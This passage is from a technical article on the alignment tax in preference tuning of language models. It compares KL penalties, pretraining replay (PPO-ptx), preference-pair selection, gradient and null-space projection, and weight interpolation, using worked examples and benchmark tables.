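The KL penalty has a known optimum, which shows what trade-off it offers in theory. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sums run over all possible answers y. Now define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β):

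π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. With this in place of r(y), the π_ref terms in J cancel and leave

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible model is therefore π\*, where π\* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

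DPO's scoring formula also comes from the rearranged equation for r. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels log Z and leaves β times the difference between their log-ratios.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model considers equally likely, and their rewards are 1 and 0:

| β | Probability of the better answer | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
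| No tuning | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The average reward here equals the probability of the better answer. Lowering β to 1 raises the reward by 0.23 and the KL by 0.11. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raises the reward by another 0.26 but the KL by another 0.54. Returns diminish because, at the optimum, a small increase in KL raises the reward by β times that increase, so the gain shrinks as β falls.

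Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so values of β from different projects aren't comparable. Doubling every reward would double the β that gives the same result. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 (with pretraining text mixed in), while Lin and colleagues, who used a different reward model, saw their PPO runs collapse below 0.05. In theory a smaller β always gives more reward. Lin and colleagues did see this between 0.3 and 0.05, but training became unstable below that.

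The kind of reward affects how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. When answers are simply right or wrong, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the nearest model that is always right drops the wrong answers and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the right ones. Its distance from the reference model is −log(p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that were right. The distance is 0.69 if half were right and 2.3 if a tenth were. A learned reward model nearly always gives two good answers different scores. With a weak penalty on distance, the best policy then puts almost all its probability on a few top-scoring answers, and the distance can grow far beyond those figures.

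The penalty also penalizes the change that the developer wants. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the usual penalty doesn't separate the total probability of correct answers from how the model divides it among them. Its alternative compares only how the two models divide probability among correct answers, so raising the total probability of those answers adds no penalty. In the two-answer example, this penalty would be zero throughout. The method needs a clear line between correct and incorrect answers, which preference tuning usually lacks.

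### Why the penalty protects other tasks weakly

The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. The algorithm computes the penalty only on prompts in the tuning set. If none of them contains a French sentence to translate, the model's translations can change completely without increasing the penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, worked out which KL distance would give a guarantee. The loss on an old task is at most

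B · √( H · D / 2 )

B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible score on a question, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL distance per token. D has to be measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's replies to them. The usual KL penalty is measured on the new task's prompts, so it can stand in for D only if the two kinds of prompt are similar.

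Even the right distance gives only a loose bound on the loss. If an answer is one token long and scored 0 or 1, a D of 0.02 per token limits the loss to ten points, but a 200-token answer needs a D of 0.0001 per token for the same limit.

Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of new reasoning tasks, such as navigation and reading financial charts. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt. Its KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and made the models worse at learning new tasks. The rewards came from checking answers rather than from human preferences, but the penalty works the same way in RLHF.

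The direction of the KL distance further weakens the penalty. It averages over the tuned model's outputs, so a behaviour the model has nearly stopped producing hardly counts. If the reference model gave an answer a 1% chance and the tuned model gives it 0.01%, the penalty is only about 0.009. Averaging over the reference model's outputs instead would give a penalty of 0.036, about four times as large.

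Sampling creates another gap between the training objective and its effect. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analysed a toy model with one old and one new behaviour, and found that the KL-penalised objective favours keeping the old one. But training uses only the answers sampled in each batch. If the old behaviour makes up 0.1% of the model's answers, a batch of 512 has about a 60% chance of containing no example of it to reinforce.

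### InstructGPT's sweep

The InstructGPT team tested whether a stronger penalty could remove the regressions. They ran PPO on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining text, using β values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 2.0, 100 times the default. In these runs they measured the distance from GPT-3, the base model, rather than from the model that PPO started from.

Ouyang and colleagues found no KL coefficient that fully restored scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and large coefficients cut the reward sharply. They got similar results when they measured the distance from PPO's starting model instead.

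A β of 2.0 is very restrictive. In the two-answer example, a full point of reward raises the better answer's probability only from 50% to 62%. If the penalty held the model that close to GPT-3 on every kind of text, its benchmark scores should have been close to GPT-3's too. Most likely, the model stayed close on customers' prompts and drifted on other text. That fits the team's conclusion that pretraining data was critical, since adding it restored the scores. Random drift in the weights from noisy PPO updates could also contribute, because a penalty on outputs doesn't prevent weight changes that barely affect those outputs.

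The sweep covers one small model, and the paper doesn't report the KL distance each run reached or repeat the runs with several seeds. Lin and colleagues tuned a larger model, OpenLLaMA-3B, by PPO with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that larger penalties reduced some of the forgetting but lowered the reward. So the penalty can reduce forgetting, but in both studies other methods gave a better trade-off.

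### *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the KL distance from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets. This seems to contradict the InstructGPT sweep.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either SFT or GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They tested it on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a Python test. As accuracy on the new task rose, benchmark scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on maths. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry questions.

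To find out why, they built a network small enough to train fully hundreds of times. They first trained it to sort images of digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits only. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so there were many equally good ways to solve the task. Across about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved partway through, forgetting on the clothing images followed a single curve when plotted against KL distance on the digits (R² = 0.96). Two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits for SFT gave different Pareto fronts but the same curve.

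In the most convincing test, the network was trained with SFT on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, and it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This suggests that distance from the original model matters more than the choice of algorithm, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT because it trains on answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

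The relationship was weaker for the language models, at 0.71. The 0.96 quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, is the figure for the digit network.

### Can both results hold?

If KL distance on the tuning prompts determines forgetting, a large penalty on that distance should prevent forgetting, but it did not in the InstructGPT sweep. The results are compatible if KL distance is a good measure of forgetting but penalizing it is a poor way to control forgetting.

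Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a KL penalty. The models' distances from the reference model varied with the learning rate, the batch size and the source of the answers, all of which change the overall size of the update. A large update changes the model's outputs on both the new task and other text, so the change on one predicts the change on the other. A KL penalty weakens this correlation because it restrains the outputs only on the tuning prompts.

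The rewards also differ. A right-or-wrong reward gives the model no reason to change further once its answers are right, whereas a learned reward can always go higher. This may be why the order of the methods is reversed in the InstructGPT results, where PPO lowered the largest model's SQuADv2 score far more than SFT did. *RL's Razor* is good evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers does little damage, but much weaker evidence about RLHF.

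Chen and colleagues separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the penalty. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points on it and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. They also ran GRPO with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.05 and at zero. The trade-off was similar in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. Training on answers that the current model had written protected the other abilities, even in a version of SFT that regenerated those answers only once per pass over the data.

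*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between KL distance and forgetting while teaching new knowledge to two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that it did not always hold. Larger distances went with more forgetting on one dataset, as *RL's Razor* predicts, but often with less on another, BioASQ. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so these results cast doubt on the link but don't refute it.

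An experiment could settle this question by repeating the InstructGPT sweep and recording the KL distance at each β on both the tuning prompts and the benchmark prompts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) already measures KL distance on the tasks that the model is supposed to retain, though for models trained by SFT and GRPO rather than on human preferences. If a strong penalty reduced the distance on the tuning prompts but not on the benchmark prompts, that would explain the sweep's results. Until someone runs this experiment, a large KL distance on tuning prompts is a useful warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that the model has kept its other abilities.

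### Other ways to limit distance

Developers can also limit the length of training, the change in the weights or the number of directions in which the weights can move. Lin and colleagues tried four such methods, along with a version of distillation, on OpenLLaMA-3B:

| Method | Rule or formula | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 |
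| L1 penalty | Subtract λ · Σ \|θᵢ − θ_ref,i\| | λ from 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Subtract λ · Σ (θᵢ − θ_ref,i)² | λ from 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Distillation | Subtract λ · ‖π(x) − π_ref(x)‖² | λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Train only A and B in W = W_ref + A·B | Rank from 16 to 512 |

Here θᵢ is one weight of the model and W is one of its weight matrices. (The paper prints the penalties with a plus sign inside a quantity to be maximised, which would reward distance. This is presumably a slip.)

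Early stopping needs no extra training, because the checkpoints already exist. For the other methods, Lin and colleagues first ran best-of-n fine-tuning until the reward levelled off and collected the winning answers. They then fine-tuned the reference model on those answers with the limit in place. Every method therefore learned from the same data, which makes this part of the comparison fair.

The L2 penalty spreads small changes over many weights, while the L1 penalty leaves most weights unchanged. Suppose that, without a penalty, training would change one weight by 0.5 and another by 0.05, that the loss for falling short is half the squared difference, and that λ is 0.1. The L2 penalty shrinks both changes by the same proportion, to about 0.42 and 0.04. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from the first, leaving 0.4, and reduces the second to zero.

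Neither penalty takes into account that some weights matter more than others. A refinement from continual learning multiplies each squared change by the weight's Fisher information Fᵢ, which is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to that weight, measured on the old task. This weighted penalty approximates the KL distance on the old task, which the usual penalty leaves out. That distance and its slope are both zero at the old weights, so for small changes the distance is approximately ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_ref,i)², if the interactions between weights are ignored. Computing the weighted penalty requires the old task's prompts and extra gradient calculations.

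Luo, Wang and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that the weights that moved most while the model learned an earlier task matter most for that task. They apply an L1 penalty to those weights only, and report less forgetting on models of three sizes. The method protects no weights during the first task. If it were used for preference tuning after SFT, it would mainly protect what the model learned in SFT, because there is usually no record of how the weights moved in pretraining.

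Distance in the weights is a crude measure of forgetting. In the digit experiments, the total L1 change accounted for 34% of the variation in forgetting and the Fisher-weighted change for 58%, compared with 96% for KL distance. Some networks changed a lot but forgot little, while others changed little but forgot a lot.

Distillation instead limits changes in the model's outputs. The reference model acts as a teacher, and the tuned model is penalised for the squared difference between their probabilities. Like the KL penalty, distillation doesn't penalise changes on inputs outside the tuning data, because it compares the models only on that data. It also penalises changes in rare behaviour even less than the KL penalty does. The answer that fell from 1% to 0.01% would add about 0.0002 to the loss before multiplying by λ.

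LoRA trains two narrow matrices for each large one and adds their product to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the matrix can change but not the size of the change, so it doesn't guarantee against forgetting. Yuan's model lost 30 points on routing even though it was trained with LoRA. Lin and colleagues found that the rank needed depended on where they applied LoRA. When they adapted only the feed-forward blocks, they needed a rank of at least 512 to reach a reasonable reward, but rank 16 was enough once they included the attention layers.

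In Lin and colleagues' tests, all five methods reduced the regressions but also lowered the reward. Nearly all had a worse Pareto front than averaging the tuned weights with the reference weights.

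## Mixing in pretraining gradients and selecting preference data

A KL penalty constrains the model only on prompts from the tuning set, so it protects other abilities weakly. Developers can instead change the training data, either by mixing in ordinary pretraining text to help preserve general abilities or by leaving out the preference pairs that cause the most forgetting.

### The PPO-ptx objective

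The best-known version of replay is the InstructGPT team's PPO-ptx. Its training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The part in square brackets is the usual PPO objective with its KL penalty, averaged over customers' prompts x and the model's answers y. In the added term, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and π(z) is the probability the model assigns to it. Raising log π(z) is ordinary next-word training. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this term and is zero in plain PPO.

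The KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference model's probabilities, whereas replay pulls it towards human-written text, so replay could improve a skill as well as preserve it. Consistent with this, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag at all three model sizes, by up to three points.

The team trained on batches of 512 answers, split into minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, they computed the PPO gradient and then the gradient on pretraining text, multiplied the second by 27.8, and updated the weights with the sum. They used eight pretraining passages for every sampled answer, or about two million passages in a run of 256,000 episodes.

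The ratio of eight passages per answer was a compromise. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so it was still forgetting. With 32, human ratings looked better in preliminary runs, but training took several times as long. The team held γ constant in these comparisons, so the extra passages made the direction of the pretraining gradient more accurate without increasing its weight. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

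Using eight pretraining passages per answer doubled the training time. Even so, the PPO-ptx run for the 175-billion-parameter model used only 1.6% of the compute needed to pretrain GPT-3.

Replay also made training more stable. At 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged, while runs with replay were less sensitive to the learning rate. But the KL penalty was still needed, because human ratings were poor when β was zero, even with replay.

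### What the added gradient does to an update

The earlier example of a model with two weights shows the trade-off. The preference loss has the gradient (1, 2), a conflicting task has the gradient (−2, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1. Replay adds γ times the task's gradient to the preference gradient before the update:

| γ | Combined gradient | Change in preference loss (first order) | Change in the task's loss |
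|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1.5) | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | (−0.6, 1.2) | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | −0.10 | −0.06 |

As γ rises, task performance recovers and the preference loss falls more slowly. At γ = 1, task performance even improves, but only a fifth of the progress on preferences remains.

In a real run, the added gradient is averaged over the sampled passages, so replay protects common skills better than rare ones. If one passage in 10,000 contained a French–English translation, a sample of two million would include only about 200 such passages.

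### Setting the strength

The team chose γ with a sweep on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of about 20 or more eliminated the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP, which no KL coefficient had done. The reward on validation prompts fell slightly as γ rose. The team settled on 27.8 and used it at every size up to 175 billion parameters. Human ratings were not sensitive to the exact value.

Labellers' preferences also differed little between PPO and PPO-ptx, except on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, where PPO-ptx did slightly worse at larger model sizes. That is a little surprising, because most of those prompts were not phrased as instructions and so were closer to the raw text that replay uses.

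### Recovery depends on the prompt

The benchmark scores show a limitation that the sweep hides. These are the F1 scores on SQuADv2:

| Size and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, zero-shot | 51.97 | 45.37 | 45.46 |
| 6B, zero-shot | 58.66 | 47.42 | 47.23 |
| 175B, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| 1.3B, few-shot | 58.86 | 48.11 | 58.33 |
| 6B, few-shot | 62.33 | 52.34 | 63.78 |
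| 175B, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |

Replay recovered almost all of the lost score at every model size when the prompt included four solved passages, but recovered none of it at 1.3B and 6B without them. The γ sweep on the 1.3B model presumably used few-shot prompts, since the zero-shot score did not recover at the chosen value.

A likely explanation is that replay preserves GPT-3's behaviour on text that resembles pretraining data, while reinforcement learning continues to change how the model responds to instructions. A passage followed by questions and answers is more common on the web than a bare instruction.

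Results on two tests of social bias fit this explanation. In CrowS-Pairs, the model gives probabilities to two sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's name, and Winogender does the same with pronouns. The score is the entropy of the choice, which is 1 when the model splits its probability evenly and 0 when it is certain. On plain sentences, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs, PPO scored 0.326 and PPO-ptx scored 0.413. PPO-ptx was within 0.01 of GPT-3 on both tests at all three sizes. When the prompt began with a request to complete the sentence respectfully, PPO-ptx scored 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs and GPT-3 scored 0.362. Plain PPO was closer to GPT-3 in that setting.

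Translation fits this pattern less well, because replay recovered more than half of the zero-shot BLEU loss at each model size, though always a smaller share than with solved examples in the prompt. Even so, a developer who tests replay only on few-shot benchmarks will probably overestimate how much it helps users who type plain requests.

### What else comes back

Pretraining text contains misconceptions and abuse as well as skills, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that replay may make some undesirable behaviour more likely. The clearest sign is on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. By automatic scoring, 52% of the 1.3B PPO model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 29% for PPO-ptx and 19% for GPT-3, and human evaluators rated PPO-ptx slightly below GPT-3. At 175B, replay lowered the automatic score by only six points.

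Mixing in pretraining gradients had a small effect on toxicity. With no special instruction, PPO-ptx was almost exactly as toxic as GPT-3 at 1.3B and 6B, while plain PPO was slightly less toxic. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering toxic content out of the replay text or adding synthetic instructions to it, but left both ideas to future work. Adding instructions might also narrow the gap between zero-shot and few-shot recovery.

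### Replay against weight averaging

Lin and colleagues tested replay with best-of-n fine-tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data is public. They added randomly sampled pretraining text to the fine-tuning data, in amounts from a quarter to four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data. Unlike the InstructGPT team, they did not multiply the loss on this text by a separate coefficient.

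Replay gave a better trade-off between reward and reading comprehension than averaging the tuned weights with the reference weights, but a worse one for commonsense questions and translation. Averaging also takes much less compute because it uses no pretraining text. At the heaviest replay setting, the model trained on five tokens for every token of alignment data.

In the InstructGPT results, the 175B model similarly recovered more fully on SQuADv2 than on translation. Reading comprehension resembles much of the text on the web, so random samples of web text should protect it better than they protect translation.

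Lin and colleagues offer a related explanation, that even the largest replay sample covered too little of the pretraining data to represent every ability. Their coverage figures are wrong, though. The main text gives about 0.01% and the appendix about 0.03%, but the largest sample was four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data. That is 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The 0.03% corresponds to a replay sample the same size as the alignment data. The correct figure is still tiny, so the error doesn't rule out the explanation, but low coverage alone doesn't prove it. A small random sample can represent common abilities well, and how well it represents a rare ability depends on how many examples of that ability it contains.

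They also consider replay impractical because developers often don't publish their pretraining data. That is an obstacle for outsiders who tune someone else's model, but not for a company that trained its own. It is hard to tell how many such companies use replay now. Lin and colleagues cite one later project that followed InstructGPT in using it, by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 doesn't say whether the model was trained with replay.

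### Scoring preference pairs

Replay leaves the preference data unchanged. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, instead looked for the pairs that cause the forgetting and trained without them. They used DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 comparison dataset, with about 43,000 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reference models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Developers had already tuned both as assistants, so the study measures the effect of further preference tuning.

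Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores. It needs at most one pass of the reference model over the data.

The **reference margin** is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, under the reference model. If it is large and positive, the model already gives the chosen answer a much higher probability per token, so there is little to gain from training on the pair. DPO trains on it anyway, because its own margin measures change from the reference model and starts at zero for every pair. If the reference margin is large and negative, the model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability per token, and reversing that takes a big change in the weights. The risk score is the absolute value of the reference margin, with positive margins weighted three times as heavily as negative ones for Llama.

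DPO's margin sums log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer, so a difference in length can produce a margin by itself. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the margin rises by 3 − 1 = 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. The risk score grows with the difference in length. Yuan's objective instead avoids the problem by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length.

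Kim and colleagues use TF-IDF to measure how similar the words in each preference pair are to those in a sample of general benchmark questions. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare across the collection. They score pairs that resemble the benchmarks as riskier.

They rescale each score to between 0 and 1, add the scores (counting similarity twice for Qwen), and keep the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

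To check the scores, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by one score at a time, cut them into five equal groups and trained Llama on each group separately. They measured the average loss on five benchmarks, which were MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HumanEval (writing Python functions) and IFEval (following precise instructions). They also measured the gain in alignment accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Each cell gives the benchmark loss and then the alignment gain, in points:

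| Risk group | Reference margin | Length difference | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The reference margin is the most useful score. The 20% of pairs with the highest margin risk did by far the most damage, and the model learned the least from them, so a developer loses little by dropping them.

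Word similarity did not predict forgetting. This contradicts part of the theory behind the measure, according to which pairs that share vocabulary with the benchmarks should interfere with the same weights. Word similarity is still useful for selecting data because it did predict how much the model learned. A subset selected without it raised Llama's alignment accuracy on helpfulness by only 2.39 points, less than a random subset did.

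### Fewer pairs or better pairs?

These are the scores for Llama after tuning on the helpfulness data, in per cent:

| Test | Before tuning | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 | 68.46 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 | 78.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 | 82.85 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 | 64.63 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 | 85.60 |
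| Average | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 | 76.00 |
| Alignment accuracy | 61.64 | 65.40 | 64.80 | 66.25 |

Tuning on all the pairs lowered scores by almost nine points on GSM8K and ten on IFEval. Tuning on the random subset lowered each score by less than two points and still achieved 84% of the alignment gain. Most of the random subset's average loss came from a seven-point drop on HumanEval, which amounts to 12 problems because the benchmark has only 164. The selected subset did better than the random one on average and had the largest alignment gain of the three.

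The random subset's result suggests that much of the benefit comes from training for fewer updates. All runs made three passes over their data in batches of 128, so the full dataset took about 1,030 updates and a 5% subset about 50. A fair test of selection would include a run on the full dataset stopped after 50 updates, but the comparisons don't include one.

The choice of pairs also matters. Selective DPO, another method that keeps the pairs with the lowest loss under auxiliary DPO models, also used 5% of the data. It had the largest alignment gain in this test, 5.64 points, but its benchmark scores fell by 5.18 points, almost as much as after training on the full dataset. At the same length of training, the average benchmark drop ranged from under one point to more than five, depending on the pairs.

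The results for the other settings are similar. Each cell gives the average benchmark loss and the alignment gain, in points:

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

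Selection reduced the benchmark loss by 0.15 to 1.23 points compared with random choice. This effect is small, and the tables give one number per method with no spread across training runs. Kim and colleagues generated answers deterministically, but that doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The improvement in alignment accuracy is more convincing because it reached almost five points on Qwen's harmlessness data and appeared in all four settings.

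Alignment accuracy is a weak measure of what developers want, though. It uses an answer's total probability, which tends to favour short answers, and it doesn't show whether people prefer the model's answers. The benchmarks were also not entirely held out, because the team tuned the method's settings on a separate part of the same five benchmarks, while a random subset has no settings to tune. The study didn't test translation or reading comprehension, so it can't show whether selection protects abilities that the developers did not have in mind.

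### Removing the conflict from each update

OGS, a rival selection method, keeps examples whose gradients are orthogonal to the gradient of a sample of general tasks. On the helpfulness data, Llama trained with OGS lost only 1.07 points on the benchmarks but gained just 2.09 in alignment accuracy, and Qwen's alignment accuracy fell slightly. Gradient projection keeps all the data and changes the updates instead.

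The projection in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, described earlier, is closely related to replay. With preference gradient g and task gradient h, the projected gradient is

g + γ\* · h, where γ\* = −(g · h) / ‖h‖²

In the two-weight example, g · h is −4 and ‖h‖² is 5, so γ\* is 0.8, and the projected update matches the table's γ = 0.8 row. Projection is therefore replay with a weight that the algorithm recalculates at each update, just large enough to cancel the first-order damage. The developer no longer has to sweep γ. The method needs less old data, but it still needs some examples of the old tasks to compute h.

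The formula has a drawback when the two gradients agree. For a task with the gradient (2, 1), γ\* is −0.8, and the projection removes both the improvement in the task and most of the progress on preferences. Projecting only when the gradients conflict avoids this.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* instead protects the outputs of each layer. The researchers first run general reasoning data through the base model and record the vectors K that enter a weight matrix W, which give the output V = WK. They then restrict the change Δ in the matrix to the null space of K, where ΔK = 0, so the output stays at (W + Δ)K = V.

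For a recorded input of (1, 1), changing one row of W by (0.3, 0.1) would raise the output by 0.4. Removing the part of the change that lies along the input leaves (0.1, −0.1), which does not affect the output. Scaling up this remaining change would not affect the output either, so the constraint has no curvature term for the recorded inputs, unlike gradient projection. If training constrains every matrix it changes, each layer passes the same values to the next, and the network's answers on the recorded data stay the same.

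A matrix that takes 4,096-dimensional vectors has 4,096 independent input directions, and a few thousand varied tokens can use all of them, leaving no null space. A practical method therefore has to treat weakly used directions as if they were unused, which makes the protection approximate.

Researchers designed both projection methods for safety training. A reward for general helpfulness probably overlaps with more abilities than a safety reward does, so projection would remove more of what the developer is trying to teach.

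## Interpolating between reference and tuned weights

Replay, pair selection and gradient projection all change how a model trains. Weight interpolation leaves the training alone and edits the result. A developer runs preference tuning once and then mixes the tuned weights with the weights that the run started from:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_ref + α · θ_tuned

The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.30 in the reference model and 0.50 in the tuned model, it becomes 0.34 at α = 0.2 and 0.46 at α = 0.8.

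### One training run, many models

Every value of α gives a complete model that takes no more compute to run than the original. The developer can create ten of these models, measure the reward and held-out scores of each, and plot a trade-off curve without any further training. The same kind of curve for a KL penalty requires a separate training run for each β. Interpolation is even simpler with LoRA. The tuned matrix is W_ref + A·B, so the developer only has to scale the added part to get W_ref + α·A·B.

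The idea comes from work on image models, including two 2022 papers by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* averaged the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, a method now called WiSE-FT, to improve performance on images unlike those in the fine-tuning set. *Model soups* averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues later merged language models tuned for different objectives.

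Lin and colleagues applied interpolation to the alignment tax. This is harder than what WiSE-FT did, because the two models are good at different tasks, whereas WiSE-FT only needed a model to do one task on different data.

### Why the exchange can be favourable

A model with a single weight θ shows why interpolation can work. Suppose the reward loss is (θ − 1)² and the held-out loss is θ². The reference model is at θ = 0, where the held-out loss is lowest, and tuning moves it to θ = 1, where the reward loss is lowest. The interpolated model is then at θ = α. Its reward loss is (1 − α)² and its held-out loss is α²:

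| α | Share of the reward gain kept | Share of the held-out loss suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The model halfway between the reference and tuned weights has three quarters of the reward gain and a quarter of the damage. Moving the interpolation coefficient from 1 (the tuned model) back to 0.8 loses 4% of the reward gain and removes 36% of the damage, because near the tuned model the reward curve is almost flat and the held-out curve is at its steepest.

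The best α depends on how the developer weighs reward loss against held-out loss. If both count equally, the total is lowest at α = 0.5. If a unit of reward loss counts four times as much as a unit of held-out loss, the weighted total is lowest at α = 0.8.

The numbers also depend on the reference model being at the optimum for the held-out task, which is seldom exactly true. If the held-out loss is θ² + 2θ, it is already rising at the reference model, and the halfway model has 42% of the tuned model's increase in loss instead of 25%. If the held-out loss is (θ − 0.5)², the halfway model does better on the held-out task than both the reference and tuned models. Something similar may happen with commonsense questions, where accuracy in the OpenLLaMA experiment rose before it fell.

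### How interpolation differs from a stronger KL penalty

For small changes in the weights, interpolation has nearly the same effect on the tuning prompts as a stronger KL penalty. Suppose the network's output scores change in proportion to the weights, and take an answer that is one token long. The interpolated model's scores then lie on the line between the two models' scores, which makes its probabilities a weighted geometric average:

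π_α(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_tuned(y)^α

The best model under a KL penalty is π_tuned ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting this gives π_α ∝ π_ref · exp(αr/β), which is the best model for a penalty of β/α, so interpolating halfway is like doubling β. In the earlier example with two answers, the better answer had a probability of 0.73 at β = 1. Interpolating halfway would reduce that to 0.62, the same as at β = 2.

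The penalty doesn't cover prompts outside the tuning set, whereas interpolation shrinks every change in the weights, including those that affect French, even if nobody tested the model's French.

### When the straight path is not the best one

In a model with one weight, every method produces the same curve. Early stopping visits the same points between 0 and 1, and an L2 penalty of strength λ puts the optimum at 1/(1 + λ). Interpolation can do better or worse than other methods only when the model has several weights that matter to different degrees.

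Take two weights that both start at 0 and end at 1. The reward loss is (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)², and the held-out loss is θ₁² + 9θ₂², so the second weight matters nine times as much to the held-out task. These two models have the same reward loss:

| Model | θ₁ | θ₂ | Reward loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Unequal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.62 |

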